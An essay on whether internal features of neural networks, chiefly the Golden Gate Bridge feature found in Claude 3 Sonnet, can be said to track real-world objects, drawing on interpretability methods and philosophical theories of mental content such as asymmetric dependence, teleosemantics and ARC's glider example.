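# When an Internal Feature of a Neural Network Can Be Said to Track a Real-World Object

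## What it means to say a feature tracks an object

In interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, a feature is a pattern inside a network that researchers treat as a single unit. They usually name it after its supposed target, which is something outside the network, such as a curve, a city or a famous person. A feature tracks its target if it varies with the target itself, and not merely with something that usually accompanies it. For example, a smoke alarm varies with smoke, which often accompanies fire, but it may not track fire, because burnt toast also sets it off.

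The best-known named feature belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. That May, Anthropic's researchers reported a pattern in the model that became active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and they named it after the bridge. Philosophers still argue over this feature. The bridge is a single, famous, heavily documented object, so if naming features after objects ever works, it should work in this case.

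### Activations, features and ways to study them

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates that list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They last only while the network processes an input, unlike the weights, which are numbers learned during training. You can picture the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

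A single dimension, or neuron, usually does not stand for just one thing. Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so one neuron may become active both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more things than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of them. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A feature, which they call a "central yet elusive" notion, may therefore be a single neuron or a direction that runs across many neurons.

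One of the two main ways researchers look for features is to train a probe, a simple model that reads a chosen property from activations. They label some inputs by whether they have the property (for example, whether they mention the bridge), fit the probe to the activations those inputs produce at one layer, and test it on new inputs. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it.

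A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations, *x*, as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, b is a constant offset, and each fᵢ is a non-negative number giving the strength of element i in this x. The autoencoder computes fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the terms, which drives most of the fᵢ to zero. The features are the dictionary elements, and training determines what they are. After training, a researcher (or another language model) looks at the inputs on which an element is strongly active and proposes a name as a hypothesis.

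To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers change its activation directly, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the result with the original output. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation, and holding it at a chosen value is called clamping.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort these methods by the kind of question they can answer, using a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association (does A go with B?), the middle is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Probes and autoencoders reveal associations and clamping reveals the effects of interventions, but evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. According to the paper, neither automated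 descriptions nor interventions can determine precisely what a feature means.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million elements, including the bridge feature (element 31,164,353), though roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

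The bridge feature's highest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. One came from a traveller hurrying to see it before sunset, and another from a passage about a different structure that people often compare with it. The researchers then fed the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in all six languages. It also fired on images of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

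The feature also activated, more weakly, on text about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the feature's description fit the text for about a thousand activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Only the strong activations scored high. They offer several possible explanations for the weaker ones. The strength of the activation might encode confidence that the bridge is present, or closeness to a central example. The dictionary might have separated its elements badly, almost-perpendicular directions might interfere with each other, or the feature's name might be slightly wrong. They found it harder to determine how reliably the feature activates when the text *is* about the bridge, and they give no general measure of this.

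*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading posted soon afterwards, objects to the feature's name because of the weak activations. Anthropic's own grader rated the bridge irrelevant to the median piece of text where the feature is active. The label fits only very high activations, which make up less than a tenth of the total, according to an estimate made by eye from the published graph. The reply, which Anthropic's researchers also make, is that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a fair defence of the name as shorthand, but any claim about tracking has to be limited to strong activations and should specify how strong.

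The feature became famous after researchers clamped it to ten times the highest value it had reached on its own. Sonnet would normally answer a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI model and had none. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's account for general readers, reports that the altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic put a version with the feature amplified online for 24 hours. According to the company's announcement, this model advised a user with $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Willison (2024) reports that he asked for pet pelican names and got "Golden Gate" first.

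Anthropic concluded that such features not only correlate with the presence of a concept in the input but also shape the model's behaviour, and so are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The effect on behaviour is well supported, but the claim about representation needs more evidence. Amplifying a feature shows what it makes the model write about, and the feature could produce the same writing while tracking any of a great many different targets.

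### Which target?

Part of the trouble is that the word "feature" is ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, points out that leading papers use "feature" sometimes for something inside the network and sometimes for what the network detects, such as a dog's head or a patch of red. Philosophers separate the vehicle (the internal state that does the representing) from the content (what it represents). Using "feature" only for the internal pattern and "target" for the thing outside makes the same distinction. How Sonnet stores the bridge feature is then a separate question from what the feature stands for.

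A target may also be a kind or an individual. The smallest of the three dictionaries contained a feature for transit infrastructure, active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and another for popular tourist attractions, active on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Any bridge is a correct match for the transit feature. Tracking one particular bridge is harder, because a perfect replica in another city would look the same but be a different object.

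Element 31,164,353 could track the steel bridge in San Francisco, the bridge's name, or its appearance. The foreign-language test counts against any particular string of letters, but a feature for the bridge's names in many languages would also have passed, because the first sentence of an encyclopedia article almost always contains the subject's name. The images are stronger evidence against a feature for names alone, since a photograph need not contain a name. However, a feature that responded only to the bridge's names and appearance could pass both tests.

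The hardest alternative to rule out is that the feature tracks the way people write about the bridge. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that the feature corresponds to an entity with a city, an appearance, a name and a reputation among tourists, rather than being a sum of separate responses to "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge". But it concludes only that such structures track and reactivate profiles "inherited from human language". The feature's neighbours in activation space fit that reading. Anthropic lists Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which are things people mention together more than things that resemble a bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether language models represent real-world entities or only patterns in how words occur.

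The question is hard because Claude 3 Sonnet has no direct contact with the bridge. People saw the bridge and wrote about it or photographed it, some of those texts and photographs ended up in the training data, and training adjusted the model's weights. The feature becomes active only later, when a user types a prompt. If the bridge fell down tonight, nothing in the model would change until someone gave it that information.

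*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that counterfactual dependence need not pass along a chain, so a feature can depend on the text, and the text on the bridge, without the feature depending on the bridge. Suppose the city painted the bridge grey. Guidebooks would change, so the text depends on the bridge. The feature would not fire on a guidebook that left the bridge out, so the feature depends on the text. Yet it might fire exactly as before when the guidebooks described a grey bridge instead of an orange one. The paper allows for an exception where the middle link is a bottleneck through which all the information must pass. Human writing and photography are such a bottleneck for the bridge, which gives some reassurance, but the paint example passes through it too, so dependence on the bridge still has to be shown for particular changes to it.

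### What a tracking claim would require

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the same feature. Sensitivity to the bridge is not enough, since a feature for all monuments would also have it. Even a specific correlate of the bridge may fall short of being *about* the bridge, and the paper discusses further criteria. Several authors have proposed such criteria, but their lists only partly overlap, and none is standard. Williams and colleagues describe two of these lists. Harding turns philosophical theories of content into tests for probes and interventions, while Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for states that resemble beliefs, which they treat as matters of degree. The conditions below seem best treated the same way, and some also have formal versions.

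A feature carries information about a target if its state changes the odds that the target is present or has some property. The bridge feature meets this condition because a strong activation makes it much more likely that the bridge is under discussion. This is the easiest condition to meet, and the bridge's name meets it equally well.

The use criterion requires that the network's later computation depend on the feature in a way that fits the object it is said to track. Clamping the feature gives evidence of this dependence, but only at ten times the feature's natural maximum. A test closer to normal operation would suppress the feature while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge, and check whether the model can no longer answer them but can still answer questions about the Eiffel Tower.

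Counterfactual dependence is a stricter standard than correlation. It requires that the feature would have been different if the target had been different. To test whether a feature tracks the Golden Gate Bridge, we have to separate the bridge from the words and topics that usually appear with it. The feature should activate on an indirect description that doesn't name the bridge, and remain inactive when "Golden Gate Bridge" is the name of a racehorse. Both results should occur because of whether the text refers to the bridge, which an average over many prompts may not reveal.

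A link between feature and target is robust if it survives changes of wording, medium, context, training run and data distribution. The bridge feature responds to the bridge in six languages and in images, which is evidence that its link is robust. It is less clear whether a newly trained autoencoder would find the feature again. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest dictionary and found counterparts for only 7 among those listed for the largest. The count was made by hand from lists that may not have been complete, so it suggests that features may not recur but doesn't reliably measure how often they do.

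Refinability means that researchers can divide a feature, or update it with new facts, and the result still concerns the same target. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the bridge feature split this way, the new features might concern the towers, the toll plaza and the history, but they should all still relate to the same bridge. A model that learned of the grey paint should likewise attach the new colour to the existing object rather than create a second one.

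Tracking over time is the condition that most plainly separates an individual from a kind. The feature must keep picking out the same object while that object moves, changes or goes unobserved. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with the game of cups and balls, where a player has to keep identical cups distinct and recognise the ball when it reappears. Bridges don't move, but they do change, and a story can go for pages without mentioning them. The feature would have to pick out the same bridge when a novel set during its construction mentions it again as "the unfinished towers", and it would have to avoid responding to the replica.

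All of these assume that a feature can be in error. If the feature tracks the Golden Gate Bridge, its weak response to Alcatraz is a small mistake. That response would be correct if the target were "the Golden Gate Bridge or, faintly, anything like it". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a target can always be widened to include whatever activates the feature, and then no activation counts as a mistake.

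## Thought experiments about what an internal state refers to

The disjunction problem predates language models. From the 1970s on, several philosophers tried to explain how a brain state could be about a horse using only physical facts, without an outside interpreter to supply the meaning. A researcher who names a feature has much the same task. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, the speakers, John and Steve, treat the two as basically one problem and complain that most interpretability work ignores the difficulty that the philosophers' early attempts failed to solve.

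Those attempts started from causes. In 1977 Dennis Stampe drew attention to photographs of identical twins. A photograph of Judy may resemble her twin Trudy just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that, for a causal theorist, the picture is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. By the same reasoning, a state refers to whatever causes it.

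Fred Dretske made a version of this precise in 1981. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets it out, a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C given R is one, provided that certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but only until people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them. After that the bell no longer indicates a visitor at all. Indication therefore leaves no room for a false alarm, whereas a thought can be false, and a feature that tracks something should be capable of error too. (Harding's tests for probes include one for misrepresentation.)

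### The cow at night

Someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. The cow activates the internal state that horses normally activate. Steve points out that if the state refers to whatever it correlates with, then it refers to "horse, or cow at night", and the viewer has made no mistake.

His other example concerns an individual. Suppose a neuron fires reliably for pictures of the actress Halle Berry, and then fires for a picture of an impersonator. We want to say that the neuron got it wrong, but the correlation fits "Halle Berry or an impersonator" just as well. This case is harder than the cow example because better lighting would reveal the cow but wouldn't distinguish a good enough impersonator from Halle Berry.

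Some numbers show how badly correlation does here. Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 scenes, of which 100 contain horses and 20 contain cows at night, and one feature fires on exactly those 120. Mutual information measures how much the feature's firing tells us about a proposed target:

I(F; T) = H(T) − H(T | F)

F indicates whether the feature fires, T indicates whether the target is present, and H measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no condition with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

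If the target is "horse", H(T) is 0.469 bits, because horses appear in 10% of the scenes. When the feature is silent, there is never a horse, so no uncertainty remains. The feature fires in 12% of the scenes, and there is a horse in 100 of every 120 of them. This leaves 0.650 bits of uncertainty in those scenes, or 0.078 bits averaged over all scenes. The feature therefore carries 0.469 − 0.078, or about 0.39 bits, of information about horses. If the target is "horse or cow at night", H(T) is 0.529 bits, because that condition holds in 12% of the scenes. The feature fires in exactly those scenes, so no uncertainty remains and it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the condition.

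A researcher who looks for the target about which the feature carries the most information will pick "horse or cow at night". Changing the numbers would not help, because a feature can carry no more information about a target than H(F), the uncertainty in its own firing, and it always carries that much about "whatever makes this feature fire". The feature also fails Dretske's strict test for indicating horses, because the probability of a horse given that it fires is only 0.83.

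Some philosophers have nevertheless defended the rule. *Informational Theories of Content* describes a family of views on which a state represents the entity with which it has the strongest statistical dependence. Usher, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), states this in terms of mutual information and claims that it solves the problem of misrepresentation. It does if the list of candidates is short, because the feature carries only 0.06 bits about "cow at night", far less than about "horse". But this requires a reason to exclude "horse or cow at night" from the list.

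Under Robert Rupert's 1999 proposal, a state refers to the natural kind, such as a species or chemical substance, that triggers it most reliably. Suppose another 80 of the scenes show cows by day. Then cows trigger the feature 20% of the time and horses 100%, so the target is "horse". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that asking a small child "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may produce thoughts of pigs more reliably than pigs do. The restriction to natural kinds also rules out bridges, cities and every individual object, and therefore most of the targets that made feature-naming famous.

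One could also require less, so that a belief has a certain content whenever the two are positively correlated. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that error is then obviously possible. In the example, the feature correlates with horses but sometimes fires without one. However, it also correlates with "horse or cow at night", so correlation alone allows for mistakes but doesn't settle which firings are mistakes. Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would favour the narrower content, but this requires much more than correlation.

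Another early suggestion was to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. Fodor asked why the state should then mean "horse" and not "horse in good light", and why it should keep that meaning after dark. Limiting claims about the Golden Gate Bridge feature to its strong activations is a similar move. It makes the claims more accurate, but we would need a reason to call the weak activations errors other than that they don't fit the feature's name.

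### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor, who named the disjunction problem, published a solution in 1987. He noticed that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. A cow at night sets off the "horse" state only because horses do, while horses would still set it off even if cows never did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory as three conditions. A state X means "horse" if:

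- it is a law that horses cause X;
- anything else that causes X does so only because horses do, while the link from horses to X does not depend on those other links in return;
- this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of what came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food earlier made it salivate, but the dog's salivating doesn't mean "food".

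A researcher could test for the dependence Fodor describes in a neural network, though nobody could attempt anything similar on a brain. The researcher would lightly retrain the network until cows at night no longer activate the feature, and check that horses still do. They would then start again from the original weights, retrain until horses no longer activate the feature, and check whether cows at night have also stopped activating it. If both checks succeed, the response to cows depends on the response to horses but not the reverse, as Fodor's theory requires. The test would not be conclusive, because many different changes to the weights would break the link with horses, and they might affect the response to cows differently.

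The theory has more trouble with the intermediate causes that always lie between an object and the state. Dogs, for example, affect the brain through patterns of light on the retina. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer cause the state, but the old retinal pattern still would. If the retinal pattern no longer caused the state, dogs wouldn't either. The link from dogs therefore depends on the link from the retinal pattern, so the theory wrongly implies that the state means the pattern.

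This theory can be applied to the bridge feature. If the city renamed, repainted and rebuilt the bridge, new writing and photographs of it might not activate the feature, though the old name still would. If words and images stopped activating the feature, the bridge could not activate it either. Because the feature responds to pictures and to words in several languages, there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory gives the feature no target.

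Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that a microelectrode could set off almost any brain state, and that its power to do so would not depend on dogs or horses. The objection is especially strong for features, because clamping a feature is the same kind of intervention. Clamping works whether or not any input ever activated the feature, so every feature a researcher can edit has a possible cause that violates Fodor's second condition. A defender of Fodor could count only causes that arrive through the network's input, but that extra restriction needs its own defence.

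Things that nobody can tell apart are also a problem for asymmetric dependence theories of meaning. People once could not distinguish jadeite from nephrite and called both of them jade. If the link from either mineral to the thought were broken, the other link would break too, so the dependence is symmetrical and the thought can mean neither mineral. A perfect replica of the Golden Gate Bridge would raise the same problem for thoughts about the original. Laws also connect properties rather than individuals, so there may be a law about horses, or even about unicorns, but not about one particular bridge.

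The most general complaint is that the theory doesn't explain the dependence itself, such as why cows at night should activate a state only because horses do. The natural answer is that the viewer mistakes the cows for horses, but that assumes the state already means "horse". For a network, we could instead give a mechanical answer, such as that the feature responds to a large four-legged outline, which both animals have. But then the feature's response to the outline seems more fundamental than its response to horses.

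### Functions fixed by selection

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only the pumping explains why their descendants have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a stopped heart still has that function even though it fails to perform it. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers use the same idea to explain how an internal state can misrepresent something. If a state's function is to mark horses, it malfunctions when it fires for a cow. Theories of this kind are usually called teleosemantics.

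John, in the LessWrong dialogue, applies the idea to neural networks, with training in place of natural selection. On this account, a feature's target is whatever training shaped it to respond to, so researchers would have to study the training as well as the finished network. He claims only that the account deals with misrepresentation, which correlations don't, and not that it is the right one. Researchers can also check the training data, a kind of record that evolution didn't leave. If the data included cows at night, and firing on them made the network's output worse, then training penalized those firings and we have grounds for calling them errors.

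The training set might, however, contain no cows at night. One commenter on the dialogue imagines the equivalent case for a person, none of whose ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Selection then never acted against the state firing for such a cow, but it never favoured firing for the particular horse the person sees this evening either. Both responses are by-products of earlier successes with other animals. The commenter therefore proposes judging the state by future selection. If a friend points out the cow's horns and the state stops firing for cows from then on, it was malfunctioning before. If nothing ever corrects it, it was a working detector of horses and cows at night. This proposal doesn't settle whether a state is malfunctioning in a network whose weights no longer change.

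Even a complete history would leave open how to describe what selection favoured. The standard example is the internal state that makes a frog snap at anything small, dark and moving, which is how it catches flies. Millikan thinks the state's meaning is determined by its "consumer", the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses this state, and it helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state means "frog food". *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same rule to monkeys' alarm calls, where the behaviour of the monkeys who hear a call determines what it means. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutrition, so she argues that selection cannot have favoured a response to nutrition, and that the state means "something small, dark and moving".

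Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. Those with the mutation enjoy this state, and climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. As a result they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run up to a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of them. On Neander's theory the state means "red".

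Neither approach directly implies that the bridge feature refers to the bridge. Words and images activate the feature, so under Neander's rule it refers to words and images. During pretraining, when the model learned to predict the next token, the feature presumably helped it predict how certain texts continue. It would help just as much with a novel full of false statements about the bridge, so under Millikan's rule it seems to refer to texts on a certain topic. Steve makes a related point in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. When a language model writes that Santa exists, we can call that false, but by its own standard the model may be predicting the next tokens well.

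The bridge itself seems to help explain why the feature was useful, since "orange" is a good guess after "the Golden Gate Bridge is painted" because the bridge is orange. But this makes the feature's function too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an antelope gene that changed the shape of haemoglobin, which increased oxygen uptake and let the animals reach higher ground with richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for this whole chain of effects. Similarly, training could have favoured the bridge feature for responding to the words, for picking out the topic and for fitting the facts about the bridge, and nothing in the training history determines which of these is the feature's target.

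*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that none of the many replies to Fodor's version of the objection is convincing. Bergman also finds no consensus on how to answer it, and suggests accepting that some states have indeterminate content, much as "bald" has no sharp boundary. That may be the easiest option for interpretability researchers to accept, but those who do should stop writing "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" as if the feature's content were determinate.

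Commenters on the dialogue raise two worries specific to neural networks. First, training acts on the performance of the whole network, and perhaps not on any single part. A network could recognise horses well with components that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it has enough of them and combines them properly. None of those components would have the function of marking horses. Second, if a cat feature in a sparse autoencoder also activates for raccoons, the network may be confusing the two animals, or the autoencoder may have extracted the feature badly. Even if the confusion is real in the layer under study, later layers may correct it. A researcher has to rule out these possibilities to establish a case of misrepresentation.

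Finally, some philosophers reject the appeal to history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a creature that forms by coincidence when lightning strikes a swamp and that is physically identical to a human being. It behaves as we do but has no history of selection, so on theories that require such a history, its states are about nothing. The same would be true of a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match Claude 3 Sonnet's. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object that a state's history is outside the system and so cannot affect what the system does now. They argue that if reference is to help explain behaviour, something inside the system has to determine it.

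### Errors as failed predictions

According to the most popular reply among the dialogue's commenters, whether the observer is mistaken depends on the observer's predictions, not on the state's history. One commenter suggests that calling a cow at night a horse is a mistake if it leads the observer to predict badly, for example about what a flashlight will reveal. An observer who expects an even chance of brown fur or black-and-white patches is using the state to mean "horse or cow at night", but one who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong.

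In the worked example, suppose that whenever the feature fires, the network's later layers produce outputs suited to a horse with 83% confidence. That confidence matches the actual odds, and the feature does no harm. If the later layers instead produce outputs suited to a horse every time, they are wrong on one firing in six. John's own example is an image-generating network that removes noise from pictures. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, it might activate its horse feature and clean up the picture as if it showed a horse. Comparing the result with the original would show whether the network had drawn a mane in place of horns.

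In the 83% case, a network that treats the feature as evidence of "horse or cow at night" will give the same answers, with the same confidence, as one that treats it as imperfect evidence of horses. So although predictions can distinguish a careless system from a careful one, we can't use them to determine what the careful one is tracking.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya develop the reply into a theory. You see what you take to be a snake on the path. You expect it to be scaly and able to bite, so you take a detour, but if it turns out to be a rope, you can recognise that you were wrong. They hold that a state is supposed to indicate snakes, for a given system, to the extent that the system can detect when it has applied the state in error. They built a small simulated circuit with units for salt and sugar. The salt unit has two patterns, "looking" with "white" and "tasting" with "salty".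 If the circuit is tasting something and "salty" is missing, an error unit fires and suppresses the salt unit. Another kind of error unit fires when something appears that salt doesn't explain.

By this standard, they think ordinary feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, don't represent anything. Suppose such a network labels a young face with painted wrinkles as old. By the network's own criteria this isn't a mistake, because it responded to wrinkles and the wrinkles are there. Nothing in the network predicts further, hidden properties of age that could turn out to be missing.

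The case of language models is less clear. The computation for each token runs in one direction, but the model can still use earlier tokens when it processes the next one. A passage may mention the Golden Gate Bridge and reveal two sentences later that this is the name of a racehorse. If the bridge feature then stops activating and the model starts predicting words about jockeys, that looks something like correcting a mistake, but it could also be just a response to more words. To tell which, we would have to find out whether anything in the model detects the conflict between the earlier reading and the new text.

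Failed predictions have one advantage in a language model, which is that they can be identified without a theory of reference. In the flashlight case, the prediction "I will see a horse" refers to horses, so it needs a theory of reference as much as the original state did. A next-token prediction only has to be compared with the token that follows. But this comparison detects only errors about text. If every guidebook in the training data wrongly described the bridge as grey, a model's prediction of "grey" would never fail.

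Another commenter suggests that we shouldn't divide states into correct and mistaken ones. A child's idea of Santa correctly includes the red clothes and the presents, and the child can predict how a man playing Santa in a shopping centre will behave. The child's one big error is believing that Santa exists. But a child who says that Santa lives in the desert and has a venomous stinger is talking about scorpions. On this view, an idea refers to the thing that most of it fits, provided that some process of optimisation produced the fit. The second condition rules out coincidences, such as a novelist happening to describe a real murder. This combination suits the bridge feature better than any of the purer theories, but naming a feature then requires evidence about everything the network associates with it and about how the network was trained.

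### What the world has to supply

All these theories assume that the things referred to, such as horses and bridges, exist. *The Pointers Problem* starts with a case where that assumption fails. Suppose you care about the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. You want the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. The essay is about human values, which mostly concern things that people infer and never observe directly. An AI that served those values would have to know what in the world they concern. Its general question is which variables in the environment, if any, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's model of the world, and what "correspond" means.

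Some internal states, such as a concept of ghosts or of perpetual motion machines, correspond to nothing in the world. Trees, however, recur all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could find the pattern. Before asking whether a feature named "X" tracks X, we should be able to say what makes X one thing without appealing to the network or to our own word for it.

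For an individual object this is surprisingly hard. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth imagines a simulation of a garden that follows every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. The task is to write code that can find the same flower later, draw a box around it, and list the particles inside it. The flower may move, bloom, wilt and replace most of its molecules, and similar flowers may grow next to it. (Psychologists call the temporary mental record that a person keeps of one moving thing an object file; the code needs the thing itself.) The obvious definitions all fail:

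| The flower is ... | It fails because ... |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the boundary at the start | most of them get replaced |
| whatever is in that region of space | the flower can move |
| whatever looks like the original | the flower wilts, and other flowers look the same |
| an instance of a recurring pattern | there may be no other flowers |
| a continuous region of high density | someone can put the flower in a bucket of water |
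| the cells that contain its DNA | a technique for enlarging tissue under the microscope can burst the cells, and it is still the same flower |

Wentworth's own answer relies on a definition of abstraction. Let X be the detailed variables to be summarised, such as the positions of all the flower's molecules. Let Y be variables far away, and Z the noisy variables in between. Most of the detail in X gets lost in Z, and only a summary of it, f(X), makes any difference to Y:

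P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Once you know the summary, you can learn nothing more about distant things from the remaining detail. A flower's summary includes its outer shape, which affects air currents, insects and the eyes of anyone looking, but leaves out most of the arrangement of its cells.

Suppose a boundary through space and time starts around the flower but doesn't follow it when it moves. The flower ends up outside the boundary and counts as "far away". Its cells are still arranged much as they were, so their starting arrangement now carries a great deal of information about something far away, and the summary has to include all of it. A boundary that follows the flower avoids this. Wentworth proposes that the flower is whatever lies inside a boundary for which any slight shift would make the summary larger. He adds a penalty for complicated boundaries, to exclude ones that follow every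 particle the flower has touched.

This handles the cases in the table. Replacing molecules is harmless because the information lies in their arrangement, and lookalike flowers have different arrangements inside. A person can use the idea without knowing the arrangement. It's enough to expect the veins in the petals to be where they were yesterday.

The essay doesn't test the proposal, but Wentworth suggests trying it on a wave, whose water keeps changing as it moves. Commenters supplied many hard cases. A petal has its own minimal boundary, but it doesn't match what the user drew. A flower minus one cell also has one, though nobody would normally think of it as an object. Wentworth replies that we could keep track of it if we had to. The north half of a flower and a particular cubic metre of air have no such boundary, which seems right, since it isn't clear where that cubic metre is five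 minutes later. The seat of a one-piece plastic chair is a harder case, because people do treat it as a thing. Words like "running" and "cold" don't pick out anything with a stable inner structure, so the account would cover only some of the targets researchers name.

Another commenter thought that image recognition had more or less solved the problem already. Wentworth replied that an image classifier distinguishes two flowers only by how they look, unless someone trains it to do otherwise. The same is true of a feature that responds only to how the bridge looks. The bridge differs from its replica in details such as rivets, cracks and repairs, and information about those details does not spread far from the bridge.

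The definition also limits what a language model could learn. If Y is everything that people have written and photographed, then f(X) contains everything about the bridge that anyone could recover from the training data, including its colour and toll but not the arrangement of atoms in the north tower. So a feature in a language model could at best track the bridge through this summary. People who have never visited San Francisco are in much the same position, and we don't usually deny that they can think about the bridge.

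### Gliders in the Game of Life

Wentworth says what the object is but not how to find it inside a model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, works on that question in a much simpler world, the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one square to the right and one square down after four steps.

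ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes imaginary scientists who don't know about gliders. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps (0.1% of 0.1%). The scientists find this A-B pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider. They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, and it reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns. The question is whether the model has a concept of gliders.

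Good predictions alone don't show that anything inside a model corresponds to a glider. A trivial program could produce the same surplus of A-B patterns by making B fire 100 steps after one in ten of A's firings, with nothing inside it that corresponds to one. ARC assumes a richer model that fills a grid at random with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the predicted sensor readings. ARC then looks for the reason this model produces A-B patterns.

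The crudest estimate treats all the cells as independent. It predicts that live cells die out quickly and that A and B are unrelated, so it doesn't explain the surplus. A better estimate adds one chain of events that links A and B. The starting grid has about a 0.004% chance per cell of containing the five cells of a glider. If nothing gets in its way, the glider passes through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This estimate predicts A-B patterns on about 0.004% of steps, less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate expected by chance.

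We can also use the explanation to detect whether a glider caused a new A-B pattern. If the five cells appeared and the path was clear, a glider caused it. Otherwise, it was a coincidence or had some other cause. Nobody has to recognise a glider by eye, which matters to ARC because it intends the same method for models far too large for anyone to read.

The disjunction problem also arises here. An acorn, a small pattern that spreads outwards, might occasionally trigger both sensors with the right delay. A full explanation of the surplus would include acorns, so the scientists would end up with a detector for gliders or acorns. ARC proposes setting a threshold, say 99.9% of the correlation in the training data, and searching for any explanation that reaches it without covering the new case. If gliders account for 99.99%, an explanation that omits acorns still reaches the threshold, so the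 method flags every acorn as possibly not a glider.

This is a principled reason to prefer the narrow target, and none of the earlier theories had one that worked so cleanly. But it works only if the unwanted cause is rare. Cows at night cause a sixth of the horse feature's firings, so an explanation of those firings that left out the cows would fall far short of 99.9%, and the method would return "horse or cow at night" again. To get "horse", the scientists would have to start from a stricter set of observations that cows at night seldom satisfy.

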